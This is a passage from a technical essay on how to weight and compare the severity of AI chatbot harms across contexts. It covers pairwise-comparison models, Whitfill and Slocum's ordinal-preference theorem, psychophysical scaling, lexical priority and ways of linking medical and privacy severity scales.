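The first row covers an evaluator who knows neither offsets nor units. Each context still has an interval scale, but the size of a gap on that scale doesn't count. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short proof of this result and credits it to the economist Amartya Sen. By choosing a unit and an offset, an analyst can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. The medical totals of 22 and 44 could just as well be 0 and 1, or 0 and 1,000. When comparing two systems, the evaluator can therefore use only which one did better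 in each context.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns combining people's rankings into one, applies here. The only kind of rule that satisfies the conditions for every possible set of scores is one that lets a single context decide every time.

An evaluator might try to solve this by rescaling every context so that its mildest harm is 0 and its worst is 1. B then does less harm than A, 30 against 40. But suppose the designer adds three milder privacy harms, the first 1.1 points below P1 and each of the others 1.1 points below the one before. The gap between P1 and P3 shrinks from 1 to 0.4, and A now does 2 points less harm than B. Neither system causes the added harms, so the ranking depends on irrelevant items, which violates the conditions.

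#### An offset without a unit

The third row is more surprising, because it implies that a common offset is useless if the units are free. Suppose we double the medical scores, add 1 to every score in both contexts, and then halve the medical scores. If the units are free and the common zero is arbitrary, no step loses information. But the medical scores have gone up by 0.5 and the privacy scores by 1, so the offset between the contexts was never fixed.

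Knowing that two particular harms are equally severe is more useful than this. If M1 is as severe as P1, then P3, which is worse than P1, must also be worse than M1, whatever the units. That would answer the question about needless worry and the violent ex-partner, but it wouldn't help rank systems A and B, because their ranking depends only on *k*.

#### Rough knowledge of the units

Units can be partly comparable. Most people would agree that Rome's total welfare fell when the city burned, even if Nero enjoyed it, without needing an exact exchange rate between his pleasure and other Romans' misery. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, points out that people often make judgements that require some comparability but not full comparability. He develops a continuum of assumptions between no comparability and full comparability.

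An evaluator can allow a range of weights and accept a ranking only if every weight in the range supports it. An evaluator who is confident that medicine's unit is between 0.5 and 1.5 times privacy's can conclude that B does less harm than A. If the range is 1 to 3, the evaluator can't rank A and B, but can still rank any two systems whose order is the same throughout the range. This seems to me the most useful idea here for severity, since a range of weights is much easier to defend than a single weight.

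#### Varying numbers and exponential weights

Comparing systems with missing answers is similar to comparing populations of different sizes. *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) shows that avoiding impossibility results requires more information when the number of people can differ between the options. Adding a constant to everyone's welfare raises the total more for a larger population, just as an offset counts more for a system with more scored answers.

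If welfare is the negative of the severity score, adding up strengths is one of the Kolm-Pollak rules, which rank options by a sum of exponentials. Blackorby and Bossert show that the rankings these rules produce stay the same when the same constant is added to everyone's welfare, but can change when the unit changes. An evaluator who adds up strengths therefore needs both the offsets and the units.

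### Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a related result about training language models on ordinal data, in which each record contains a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. They show that, however many records there are, no algorithm that uses only these data can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

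The proof needs only two models and two prompts. In a version with harms, two models differ only in how they answer a medical prompt and a privacy prompt. Model X answers with M1 and P3, and model Y answers with M3 and P1. A developer who thinks the step from needless worry (M1) to an overdose (M3) matters more than the step from a leaked email address (P1) to the violent ex-partner (P3) prefers X, while one who thinks the opposite prefers Y.

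Both developers say that M1 is better than M3 and that P1 is better than P3, so they produce the same data. An algorithm must therefore pick the same model for both, which will be wrong for one of them.

Disagreement between judges isn't the cause, because each dataset comes from one developer with one consistent preference. What the data lack is the relative size of the two steps. Another of the paper's theorems makes this precise. Two reward functions, *r*₁ and *r*₂, rank all models identically exactly when

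r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number *a*. The offset *b*(*x*) can differ from prompt to prompt, but the unit *a* must be the same for all of them. This is the cancellation result again, since every model answers every prompt.

Trade-offs of this kind occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a chatbot with DPO, which learns directly from votes. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. The votes contained no information about which examples' losses should be allowed to rise in order to lower the average.

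#### What the theorem leaves open

According to the paper's abstract, no algorithm "relying solely on ordinal comparisons" can systematically recover the most preferred model. The theorem is narrower, because all its comparisons are between answers to the same prompt. Asking each developer whether X or Y is better would also give an ordinal answer, and it would immediately tell the two apart.

Choices between whole systems can measure the ratio of the units. Suppose one system causes ten extra overdoses (M3 instead of M1) and another causes *n* extra ex-partner leaks (P3 instead of P1). If a judge thinks the overdoses are worse when *n* is 15 and the leaks are worse when *n* is 25, then *k* is between 1.5 and 2.5. More questions narrow the range. The choice between A and B is the same question with *n* at 20, so their ranking reverses at *k* = 2. The method assumes that every extra incident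 of a given type adds the same amount of harm, and it gives no information about the offset.

Ordinal comparisons across prompts can also sometimes show which step is larger. If a judge says that M3 is worse than P3 and that P1 is worse than M1, the medical step must be larger, so Y is worse than X. If the judge instead says that M3 is worse than P3 and M1 is worse than P1, the order alone doesn't determine which step is larger.

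Comparisons within each prompt can still get around the theorem if judges' choices are noisy, and equally so on every prompt. The gaps that the Bradley-Terry model estimates from their votes then share a unit, which is enough to rank the models. Whitfill and Slocum reject this approach because they think choice frequencies can badly misrepresent how much an improvement matters.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often an algorithm will go wrong. In one experiment, labellers judged answers to individual prompts and then chose between two whole models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the ordinal judgements alone favoured the labeller's preferred model in 83% of 401 cases, and using the amounts that labellers said they would pay for the better answers raised this to 90%. A person can weigh up three prompts together, but Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeller might need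 weeks to decide between two complete chatbots.

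## Whether a fitted score measures how much worse one harm is

Whitfill and Slocum doubt that the size of a majority shows the size of an improvement. If it did, comparisons within each prompt would be enough to rank chatbots. They give an example with two pairs of answers. The answers in the first pair differ only in an obvious spelling error, while in the second pair one answer gives accurate medical advice and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs. If 99% do so each time, the Bradley-Terry model puts a gap of 4.6 points between the answers in both pairs. An evaluator who uses the scores as weights would then give a chatbot as much credit for fixing the spelling as for fixing the advice.

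Votes show how reliably judges can tell which of two harms is worse, which psychologists call *discriminability*. The evaluator wants to know how much worse that harm is, the *magnitude* of the difference. The two often go together because large differences are usually easier to see than small ones. But some small differences are obvious, and a standard pairwise model scores them as large.

Whitfill and Slocum also tested how well the model recovers strength of preference. They trained one language model on labellers' choices and another on the amounts the labellers said they would pay for the better answer. When predicting the stated amounts for new pairs, the model trained on amounts had a mean squared error 56% lower than the model trained on choices. The amounts therefore contained consistent information about strength that training on choices hadn't recovered. However, the test favours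 the model trained on amounts, because it was trained on the quantity being predicted. Preference datasets also usually have only one vote per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, so the result doesn't show how well the sizes of real majorities would have predicted the amounts.

### Just-noticeable differences

Inferring how large a difference is from how easily people can detect it goes back to Gustav Fechner, who tried to measure sensations in *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860). Ernst Weber had found that the smallest increase in a weight that people notice is a roughly constant fraction of the weight. Suppose it is 2%, so that someone can just tell 100 grams from 102, and 1,000 grams from 1,020. Fechner assumed that every just-noticeable difference adds the same amount to the sensation. Going from 100 to 200 grams takes 35 of these steps, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. On his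 assumption, the two increases therefore feel equally large, and sensation grows with the logarithm of the weight.

An experimenter can count the just noticeable steps between two weights, but the count doesn't show that all the steps feel the same size. Thurstone's model likewise assumes equal steps without showing that they are equal. In a survey of crimes, it places two crimes one step apart when 75% of respondents judge one to be worse, and it treats every such step as the same difference in severity.

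The best defence of this assumption begins with Thurstone's argument in *The Measurement of Value* that physical measurement can't represent the intensity of human values, so anyone who wants to measure them must first establish a subjective metric. The scatter in people's judgements supplies a unit without requiring anyone to put a number on a crime. The results also match what Thurstone expected most people to say, that murder is very much more serious than smuggling and that smuggling and bootlegging are close. And if people find every crime equally hard to judge, they will confuse two crimes less often the further apart those crimes are in seriousness, so a larger majority judging one crime worse means a larger gap.

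That last step requires people's impressions of every offence to be equally noisy. Thurstone assumed this when he calculated his scale, although he called the approximation "not theoretically satisfactory". If impressions of different offences are uncorrelated, his estimates of the noise imply that two offences as noisy as seduction must be 0.42 apart on the scale for 75% of people to judge the higher-scored one worse, while two as noisy as forgery must be 0.58 apart. He thought the assumption probably had little effect on the scores, because each offence's score came from comparisons with all eighteen others.

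### Why the spelling error loses so reliably

Thurstone's general law can explain the spelling example by correlated impressions, as it does for the two near-identical address leaks. If impressions of the two medical answers are uncorrelated and impressions of the two spellings have a correlation of 0.9999, a gap between the spellings a hundred times smaller than the medical one will also produce a 99% vote.

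*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. Votes between two versions of the same model were as one-sided as Bradley-Terry predicts for a score gap 37% larger than theirs. The gap would have to be 26% larger for different sizes of a model and 12% larger for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against the same other models implied only 60.3%.

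The 37% figure depends on how the analysis treats ties, and fell to 21% when the researchers included them all. Related models also tied more often than unrelated ones. The data can't show whether the effect comes from correlated impressions or from voters who differ in how much they like features that related models share. The effect is also far smaller than a hundredfold, but two versions of a chatbot write answers that differ by much more than one word.

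A survey can reduce the problem by comparing each item with many others of different kinds. Suppose judges see a clumsy answer in two versions, with and without a spelling error, along with twenty other flawed answers. When they compare the two versions directly, 99% call the misspelt one worse, while every other pair splits evenly. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit puts the two versions only 0.18 points apart, compared with 4.6 from the direct comparison alone. Judges would call dangerous medical advice worse than most of the twenty, so its score would stay high. The fit also predicts that only 54% of judges would call the misspelt version worse than the other, so an analyst who compares predicted with observed votes will notice that the model fits this pair badly. A context that contains only two or three answers to one prompt lacks this protection.

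### What a near-unanimous vote leaves open

Even without near-copies, a vote close to 100% is a poor measure of the distance between two harms. If 99 of 100 judges call harm A worse than harm C, the gap between their fitted scores is 4.60 points. With 98 votes it would be 3.89, and with all 100 it would be infinite. At 75 votes out of 100, one extra vote moves the gap only from 1.10 to 1.15. An analyst needs about 19 times as many votes to measure a gap at 99% as precisely as one at 75%.

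Small errors in lopsided votes can also distort predictions for pairs that nobody judged. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves this for any model that depends only on score differences and converts them to probabilities with a smooth, steadily rising curve. As the vote share for one pair approaches 0% or 100%, the prediction for another pair can become arbitrarily sensitive to it. For example, suppose 99% of judges call A worse than a trivial harm C, and 98% call B worse than C. The Bradley-Terry model, which multiplies odds across linked pairs, then predicts that 67% will call A worse than B. If the vote for A over C were 98% instead, the prediction would be 50%.

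| Vote for A over C | Gap between A and C | Prediction for A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 3.9 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 99.5% |

These percentages come from Xu and Kankanhalli's example, except for the last prediction, which they print as 96% although their formula gives 99.5%. A change of less than two percentage points turns an even split between A and B into near-unanimity.

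Xu and Kankanhalli checked whether trained chatbots behave similarly. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds, in which the first animal beat the second 99% of the time and the second beat the third at a rate that varied between datasets. No example compared the first animal with the third. The model's preference between those two swung from nearly 0% to nearly 100% after comparatively small changes in the data. Some of the swings occurred where the theory doesn't predict them, which they think may be due to the model's existing biases or to difficulties in training.

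Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem if judges occasionally press the wrong button. If they do so 1% of the time, neither harm can get more than 99% of the votes in the long run, so true gaps of 10 and 20 points both produce a fitted gap of 4.6. At the top of the range, the score mostly measures how careful the judges are. The two 99% votes in the spelling example may have only that in common.

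### Asking which gap is larger

The evaluator could instead ask judges directly about magnitude, for example whether the step from needless worry (M1) to delayed treatment (M2) is larger or smaller than the step from delayed treatment to an overdose (M3). The judges then compare the two gaps themselves, so the evaluator doesn't need to infer which is larger from noise in their judgements.

*Foundations of Measurement*, by Krantz, Luce and colleagues (1971), sets out when such answers define a scale. Write *ab* for the gap by which *a* is worse than *b*. If the judge's answers satisfy five axioms, numbers exist that reproduce all of them:

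- The judge can compare any two gaps, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Reversing the gaps reverses the order. If *ab* is at least as large as *cd*, then *dc* is at least as large as *ba*.
- Gaps add up. If *ab* is at least as large as *a′b′*, and *bc* is at least as large as *b′c′*, then *ac* is at least as large as *a′c′*.
- The set of harms is rich enough to mark off any smaller gap inside a larger one, starting from either end.
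- Enough equal steps, however small, will cover any gap. (This is the *Archimedean* axiom.)

The resulting numbers *s* satisfy

s(a) − s(b) ≥ s(c) − s(d) exactly when *ab* is at least as large as *cd*

and the only freedom left is the choice of zero and unit. The result is an interval scale, like the one pairwise models are supposed to produce, but its gaps represent judged magnitude instead of discriminability. An evaluator can therefore compare the two. The votes of 75% and 75% put delayed treatment exactly halfway between needless worry and an overdose. If most judges say that the step up to the overdose is larger, the fitted scores don't measure magnitude as the judges see it.

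Comparing gaps between harms also offers a way to find a meaningful zero. A vote between an overdose and "no harm" is useless for this because nearly everyone agrees, but a judge can still say whether the step from no harm to a delayed treatment is as large as the step from a delayed treatment to an overdose. If the steps are equal, an overdose is twice as bad as a delayed treatment. Asking judges to compare a medical gap with a privacy gap would likewise give evidence about how the units of the two contexts compare.

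The questions are harder, though, and there are many more of them. The 171 pairs in Thurstone's survey form 14,535 pairs of gaps. The order of the offences settles some of these in advance, since the gap from smuggling to murder must exceed any gap inside it. A real list of harms is never rich enough to satisfy the fourth axiom, so the answers only narrow each harm's position to a range. With only three harms, the evaluator learns only which of the two steps is larger. An advantage of the method is that judges' answers can violate the third axiom. If a judge says that both parts of one gap are larger than the matching parts of another, but that the whole is smaller, no scale fits.

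### The score or its exponential

Pairwise votes alone don't show whether the score or its exponential, the Bradley-Terry strength, is the better severity weight, because both fit the votes equally well. Suppose a judge's impression of a harm is its score plus random noise. The exponential of that impression is the harm's strength multiplied by random noise. Exponentials preserve order, so the judge would make the same choices either way. The scores are the right weights if the noise is equally large for mild and grave harms, and some exponential of the scores is right if the noise grows in proportion to severity.

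The votes don't determine which exponential is correct, either. Severity is the square root of the strength if the proportional noise is half as large as the standard formula assumes, and the square of the strength if the noise is twice as large. The table shows four sets of weights that all predict votes of 75%, 75% and 90% for the medical harms. The last column shows how many patients would have to suffer a delay instead of needless worry to add as much harm as one patient suffering an overdose instead of needless worry.

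| Severity weight | M1 (worry) | M2 (delay) | M3 (overdose) | Delays equal to one overdose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| score | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2 |
| square root of strength | 1 | 1.7 | 3 | 2.7 |
| strength | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| strength squared | 1 | 9 | 81 | 10 |

A good fit to the votes therefore can't justify either choice, but one extra judgement can rule out several rows. If judges think one overdose is worse than three delays, the first two rows are wrong, and that answer doesn't depend on how noisy their original comparisons were.

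### Two ways of measuring the seriousness of crimes

Research on crime offers some evidence about which row is closer to what people say. To get weights for an index of juvenile crime, the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang wrote 141 short descriptions of offences and collected ratings from students, police officers and juvenile court judges (*The Measurement of Delinquency*, 1964). They preferred *magnitude estimation*, which asks people to give an offence twice the number if it seems twice as serious. Their index gives a killing 26 points, an injury that requires a hospital stay 7, an injury treated without one 4, and a minor injury 1. It adds up the points for all the victims, so the points are the kind of severity weights the evaluator needs.

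Magnitude estimation is meant to produce a ratio scale. In *A metric for the social consensus* (Stevens, 1966), the psychologist S. S. Stevens argued that a scale based on choices, built from how often people confuse items, is roughly the logarithm of a scale built from their magnitude estimates. His explanation was that the spread of people's estimates grows in proportion to their size. If people disagree by about 2 points over an offence rated 10, they will disagree by about 20 over one rated 100.

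The difference matters a great deal at the top of the scale. On Sellin and Wolfgang's index, the step from an injury requiring a hospital stay to a killing is 19 points, more than six times the 3-point step from a minor injury to a treated one. In natural logarithms, the two steps are 1.3 and 1.4. An evaluator who used pairwise scores as weights would conclude that a death is no further above an injury requiring a hospital stay than a treated injury is above a minor one.

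If magnitude estimates measure severity, some exponential of the fitted score is probably a better measure of how much worse one harm is than the score itself. But there are reasons to doubt that they do. In Sellin and Wolfgang's results for theft, the estimates grew roughly as the amount stolen raised to the power 0.17, so a thief had to take about 60 times as much money for the crime to seem twice as serious. That may describe how people feel about thieves, but a loss of $6,000 is 60 times as great as a loss of $100. People may also avoid very large numbers when asked for ratios.

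Warren Torgerson raised a more basic objection in *Distances and Ratios in Psychophysical Scaling* (1961). He argued that people perceive only one relation between two items, and report it as a difference or a ratio depending on which the experimenter asks for. On this view, the logarithmic relation between the two kinds of scale comes from the instructions. Someone comparing a killing with a hospital injury will put them several points apart when asked for a difference, and give one a number several times the other's when asked for a ratio, so we can't tell from either answer whether people perceive severity in differences or ratios.

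Torgerson's idea can be tested because differences and ratios order some pairs differently. If one pair of harms has severities of 1 and 2, and another has severities of 7 and 10, the first pair has the larger ratio (2 against about 1.4) and the second has the larger difference (3 against 1). A judge who can perceive both relations should therefore rank the first pair higher when asked about ratios and the second higher when asked about differences. In experiments in the 1970s on lifted weights and other simple judgements, Michael Birnbaum and colleagues found that people mostly gave the same order for both questions, as Torgerson's argument predicts.

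If harms work in the same way, the evaluator can't find out whether to use scores or strengths by asking a panel "how many times as bad?" The evaluator can still find out by asking judges to choose between one overdose and three delays, because that question has them weigh numbers of victims rather than describe a feeling. Some judges, however, will say that no number of delays would be as bad as one overdose.

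### Harms that no number of milder harms can outweigh

If harms have finite positive weights, enough cases of a mild harm outweigh one case of a grave harm. With weights of 1 for needless worry and 9 for an overdose, ten cases of needless worry count as worse than one overdose. Someone who thinks that no amount of worry could be worse than an overdose gives the overdose *lexical priority*, named after the way dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. Representing this view takes two ordinary numbers rather than one, with the first for grave harms and the second for mild ones. An evaluator compares systems on the first number and uses the second only if they tie. The view violates the Archimedean axiom, which requires that enough small steps always cover a large one.

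Pairwise votes on single harms can't show whether one harm has lexical priority over another. If every judge calls an overdose worse than needless worry, they might believe that no amount of needless worry could outweigh an overdose, or only that an overdose is five times as bad. To distinguish these views, the survey has to vary the number of people harmed, for example by comparing one overdose with a thousand people who worry needlessly and then with a million.

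The usual argument against lexical priority uses a chain of harms from an overdose down to needless worry, each slightly milder than the one before. At every link, it seems that enough cases of the milder harm would be worse than one case of the graver harm. If so, multiplying along the chain gives a number of needless worries that is worse than one overdose. A defender of lexical priority must hold that at some link, no number of cases of the milder harm would be worse than one case of the graver harm. That link might be where recovery becomes impossible, but recovery comes in degrees too, and a harm that takes fifty years to get over doesn't seem infinitely less bad than one that takes a lifetime.

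Strict priority also has a practical problem, because estimates of how often two chatbots cause overdoses will almost never be exactly equal, so every milder harm would be irrelevant to the ranking. The evaluator could treat close rates as tied, but this can produce cycles. Suppose A causes slightly more overdoses than B, and B slightly more than C. Each of these differences is small enough to ignore, but the difference between A and C is not. If A causes the least worry and C the most, then A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Reporting grave harms separately avoids the cycle but gives up the single total. A very large finite weight on grave harms keeps the total and comes close to strict priority for the numbers of incidents a test is likely to produce.

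### Judges who cannot decide

Some judges have several standards and no settled way to weigh them against each other. Thurstone's instructions gave students no way to report this. If two crimes seemed equally serious, students had to underline one anyway, "even if you have to make a sort of guess". No pair had more than five missing answers.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two reasons for being undecided. A person who must choose whether a runaway trolley spares their mother or a thousand strangers is in *conflict*, because strong priorities favor each option. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, the person is *indifferent*, because no priority strongly favors either. Their model adds up the evidence on each side separately. A judge who compares an overdose (M3) with the leak involving a violent ex-partner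 (P3) might have 5 points of evidence that the overdose is worse, based on concern about bodily injury, and 5 points that the leak is worse, based on concern about deliberate violence. For two trivial harms, the judge might have 0.1 points on each side. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference, which is zero in both cases.

Philosophers distinguish being torn between two harms from judging them equally bad by imagining one of them slightly worse. If the harms were exactly equal, that change should settle which is worse. But a judge torn between the overdose case and the ex-partner case will probably still be torn if the leak also reveals the victim's phone number. Giving the two harms equal scores therefore misrepresents this judge's view, as would any other scores.

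Forcing undecided people to answer can distort the estimated weights, depending on how they choose. Flanigan and Si simulated people with five priorities who picked among candidates for a scarce resource, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to their answers. When undecided, the simulated people flipped a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The errors in the estimated weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. When undecided people followed their top priority, its estimated weight was too high in 38 of 40 runs. Decisions based on the estimated weights lost 0.5% to 2.6% of the available value on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst case.

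These simulations show what forced answers could do, but not how often real judges are undecided. The low average losses are somewhat reassuring for a developer who needs reasonable decisions, but errors in the weights are a greater concern for an evaluator who publishes them. In other simulations, the learner needed fewer questions when people could say they were undecided. Flanigan and Si also cite experiments on kidney allocation in which participants often used such an option. A severity survey could offer "equally bad" and "I can't say" as separate answers.

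A judge may think it especially bad for a chatbot's mistakes to fall mostly on one ethnic group. Flanigan and Si call a priority like this *inseparable*, because what it implies about one case depends on what happens in all the others. They prove that comparisons of single cases can't reveal the most strongly inseparable priorities, even to someone who suspects they exist. A severity weight can't capture them either, because the tenth leaked address counts the same as the first, whoever the victims are.

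## Linking contexts through cross-context pairs and reference harms

One cross-context pair is enough to estimate the offset between medicine and privacy, provided that a point represents the same amount of severity in both. Suppose 90% of the judges call a delayed treatment (M2) worse than a leaked home address (P2). The odds are 9 to 1, so M2 must score ln 9, or 2.2 points, above P2. Both harms scored 1.1 in their own contexts, so every medical score rises by 2.2. The medical harms then score 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4, compared with 0, 1.1 and 2.2 for the privacy harms.

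Needless worry (M1) now has the same score as a violent ex-partner learning someone's address (P3), so the model predicts that judges would split evenly between them. Most people would reject that conclusion. The arithmetic is correct, so either a real panel wouldn't give M2 90% of the vote against P2, or one of the model's assumptions is false. The evaluator can check by asking judges to compare M1 and P3 directly. If 95% of them call the ex-partner worse, that pair implies an offset of −0.7, and no single offset fits both votes.

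### Which pairs to ask about

Suppose *n* judges compare a medical harm with a privacy harm, and a share *p* of them pick the medical one. The standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). A small change in *p* changes the log odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. If the within-context scores are already known, multiplying the two gives

standard error of the offset = 1 / √(n p (1 − p))

| Share picking one harm | Standard error with 100 answers | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.20 |
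|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.33 | about 280 |
| 99% | 1.0 | about 2,500 |

With 100 answers, the offset of 2.2 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.9. The predicted vote for M1 over P3 could then be anything from 34% to 66%.

The best pairs to ask about are the ones that split the judges evenly. Nobody knows beforehand which pairs those are, so it makes sense to collect a few answers on several pairs, fit the scores, and then ask the remaining questions about pairs with predicted votes near 50%. After 100 answers on M2 and P2, the next 100 could be on M1 and P3. If those 100 split evenly, the standard error falls from 0.33 to 0.17.

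The within-context scores also have errors, which add up along the path from one harm to another. With 100 votes on each of the six within-context pairs and 100 on M2 against P2, the estimated gap between M1 and P3 has a standard error of 0.44. Putting the 100 cross-context votes on M1 against P3 instead would reduce it to 0.20. An evaluator whose conclusion depends on one pair should therefore collect votes on that pair.

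A survey with *K* contexts needs at least *K* − 1 links to determine all the offsets, and any further link can test the model. For example, if medicine is two points above privacy and privacy is one point above finance, a direct comparison should put medicine three points above finance.

### Why the unit needs a second link

The votes of 90% for M2 over P2 and 95% for P3 over M1 would both fit if one medical point were worth about 3.7 privacy points, but a single offset can't fit them both. One link can't show this, because some offset will reproduce its vote whatever unit the analyst chooses for medicine. With a second link at a different level of severity, only one unit fits both votes.

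As a separate example, suppose judges split evenly between M1 and P1, and also between M2 and P3. The step from M1 to M2 must then be as large as the two steps from P1 to P3. Each medical or privacy step is 1.1 points on its own scale, so one medical point equals two privacy points. In privacy points, the medical harms score 0, 2.2 and 4.4.

In general, a medical score *u* converts to *ku* + *b* on the privacy scale. If medical harms with scores *m*₁ and *m*₂ match privacy harms with scores *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

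k = (p₂ − p₁) / (m₂ − m₁)  and  b = p₁ − k m₁

The formula for *k* shows why the links should be far apart. If each match is uncertain by 0.20 privacy points, *k* has a standard error of 0.26 when the two medical harms are 1.1 points apart, and 0.13 when they are 2.2 apart. In this case, though, an overdose (M3) is worse than anything on the privacy list, so the designer would have to add a more severe privacy harm to match it.

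System A gives more addresses to ex-partners, and system B causes more overdoses. A *k* of 2 is also the ratio at which the two systems do equal harm, so with a standard error of 0.26, the data would be compatible with either one doing less harm.

### Why even splits don't depend on noise

A 90% vote implies a gap of 2.2 only if judges are as consistent on cross-context questions as on within-context ones. If they are twice as noisy, the same vote implies a gap of 4.4 within-context points, and the offset doubles. An even split avoids this problem. In the Bradley-Terry model, the vote depends on the severity gap divided by the noise, so when the gap is zero the vote is 50% however noisy the judges are. The same is true of Thurstone's model and any other model that treats the two harms symmetrically.

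The table shows votes for M2 in the case where it matches P3. P4 is an extra privacy harm one step worse than P3.

| M2 compared with | Careful judges | Judges twice as noisy | Judges who guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| P2 | 75% | 63% | 50% |
| P3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| P4 | 25% | 37% | 50% |

The last column shows why one even vote is not enough, since judges who have no idea also split evenly. To establish a match, the evaluator should compare M2 with several privacy harms of increasing severity and check that the share of judges who pick M2 as worse falls from above 50% to below it. How steeply the share falls also shows how noisy the cross-context judgements are.

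An even split can also hide disagreement. If half the judges think M2 is far worse than P3 and the other half think it is slightly milder, the vote is 50% but the average severities differ. The match then reflects the median judge's view, and an evaluator can still defend basing a weight on it if they say that is what it represents.

### How image-quality researchers joined their scales

Researchers who measure image quality ran into the same difficulty years ago. They call the scene in a picture its *content*, and they usually compare distorted versions of one scene, such as two compressed copies of the same photograph. *Analysing the Impact of Cross-Content Pairs on Pairwise Comparison Scaling* points out that the resulting scores are relative to the set of items compared.

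*The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons* (Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues, 2018) compared pairwise scores with average ratings of the same material. The relationship was strongly linear, but the line differed between scenes, as it would if each scene's pairwise scores had their own offset or unit. Adding comparisons between scenes narrowed the confidence intervals and made the pairwise scores agree better with the ratings. That agreement is useful evidence because people gave the ratings separately, although ratings have scale problems of their own.

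In a larger project, *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality*, Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) merged four whole datasets with 4,159 images in total. Three of the datasets had ratings and one had pairwise comparisons. For each set of ratings, they estimated a slope and a constant, which are the unit and offset of that dataset relative to a common scale. They also gave each set of ratings its own noise level. They scored undistorted images as zero in every dataset.

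The researchers linked the four collections using about 6,000 new comparisons by 20 people, roughly 1% of all the comparisons in the merged data. The largest collection, with 3,000 images, had taken more than 500,000 comparisons to build. The researchers paired images of similar quality, had six people judge each pair, and refitted the scores after each batch before choosing the next one. Some of the new pairs showed the same scene, some showed different scenes, and some included an undistorted image. A second experiment used only pairs from different collections.

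To test the merged scale, Mikhailiuk and colleagues withheld a fifth of the cross-collection comparisons at a time and predicted them from the rest. On the two collections where they could compare methods, the correlation between score gaps and withheld votes averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for an earlier method that aligned the collections using automatic quality formulas and no new votes. The new scale also correctly ordered 97% of cross-collection pairs whose scores were at least one unit apart, the gap at which 75% of votes favour the higher-scored item.

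They also tried to do without the extra judgements by training a neural network to give every image a common score and convert that score to each collection's own scale with a separate straight line. The common scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with people's choices between images from different collections, even though the network had the pictures and all the original scores. A model trained on separate severity scales may therefore not learn how they fit together.

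"No harm" is a clear zero in any context, but it is less useful for linking contexts than an undistorted photograph is for linking image collections. People often can't distinguish an undistorted photograph from a lightly compressed copy, so votes between the two help measure the difference in quality. Almost everyone would judge a leaked address to be worse than no harm, so votes between those two give little information about how much worse it is.

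### Comparing gaps from two contexts

Judges can also help determine the ratio of the units by comparing the gap in severity between two medical harms with the gap between two privacy harms. Pastor, Krasula and colleagues (2022) developed this idea for images in *Improving Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling Method to Measure Inter Content Scale*. A judge sees two versions of one scene and two versions of another, and says which pair differs more. Each answer depends on the difference between two gaps, so the analyst can use standard regression software to estimate all the scores together.

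Seven versions of a scene form 21 pairs, so two scenes allow 441 possible questions, and 25 scenes allow 132,300. Pastor and colleagues used simulated judges to look for designs that need fewer answers. The judges' noise had a standard deviation of 1, the worst version of a scene could score up to 5, and 5% of answers were reversed by mistake. The table compares the number of answers each design needed with the number needed to reach the same accuracy by sampling from all possible questions.

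| Design | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Compare neighbouring steps (level 2 to 3 in both scenes) | 228% more |
| Compare steps from the undistorted image (level 1 to 5 in both scenes) | 27% fewer |
| After each judge, drop the fifth of questions with the most unequal gaps | 40% fewer |

Neighbouring steps probably did badly because they were small relative to the noise. Comparing two large gaps of similar size gives much more information about the ratio of the units, for the same reason that two matches should be far apart. The last design worked because the answer is predictable when the gaps are very unequal, so only a mistake can produce a surprising one. It still performed best when the simulated judges made mistakes 20% of the time.

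These questions can't fix the offset, because adding a constant to every medical score doesn't change the gaps between them. In the image experiments, the undistorted version of each scene serves as the zero point. The results also come only from simulated judges who could compare gaps across two scenes as easily as within one. It is an open question whether people can do this for harms, and four harms are a lot to keep in mind at once.

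### Comparing answers to different prompts

For reward models, the equivalent of a cross-context pair is a pair of answers to two different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that developers have no theoretical reason to avoid such pairs. Their main argument is that judges label these pairs more accurately, because answers to different prompts usually differ more in quality. Answers to the same prompt tend to be so similar in quality that judges often pick the wrong one.

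In Sun and colleagues' model, if the quality of answers to one prompt has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's noise is 1, judges label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If differences between prompts raise the standard deviation across all answers to 2, judges label 77.8% of cross-prompt pairs correctly. They prove that judges label cross-prompt pairs at least as accurately on average as same-prompt pairs if the quality of answers to each prompt is spread symmetrically around a single peak and if judges' accuracy rises with the gap in quality, with diminishing returns.

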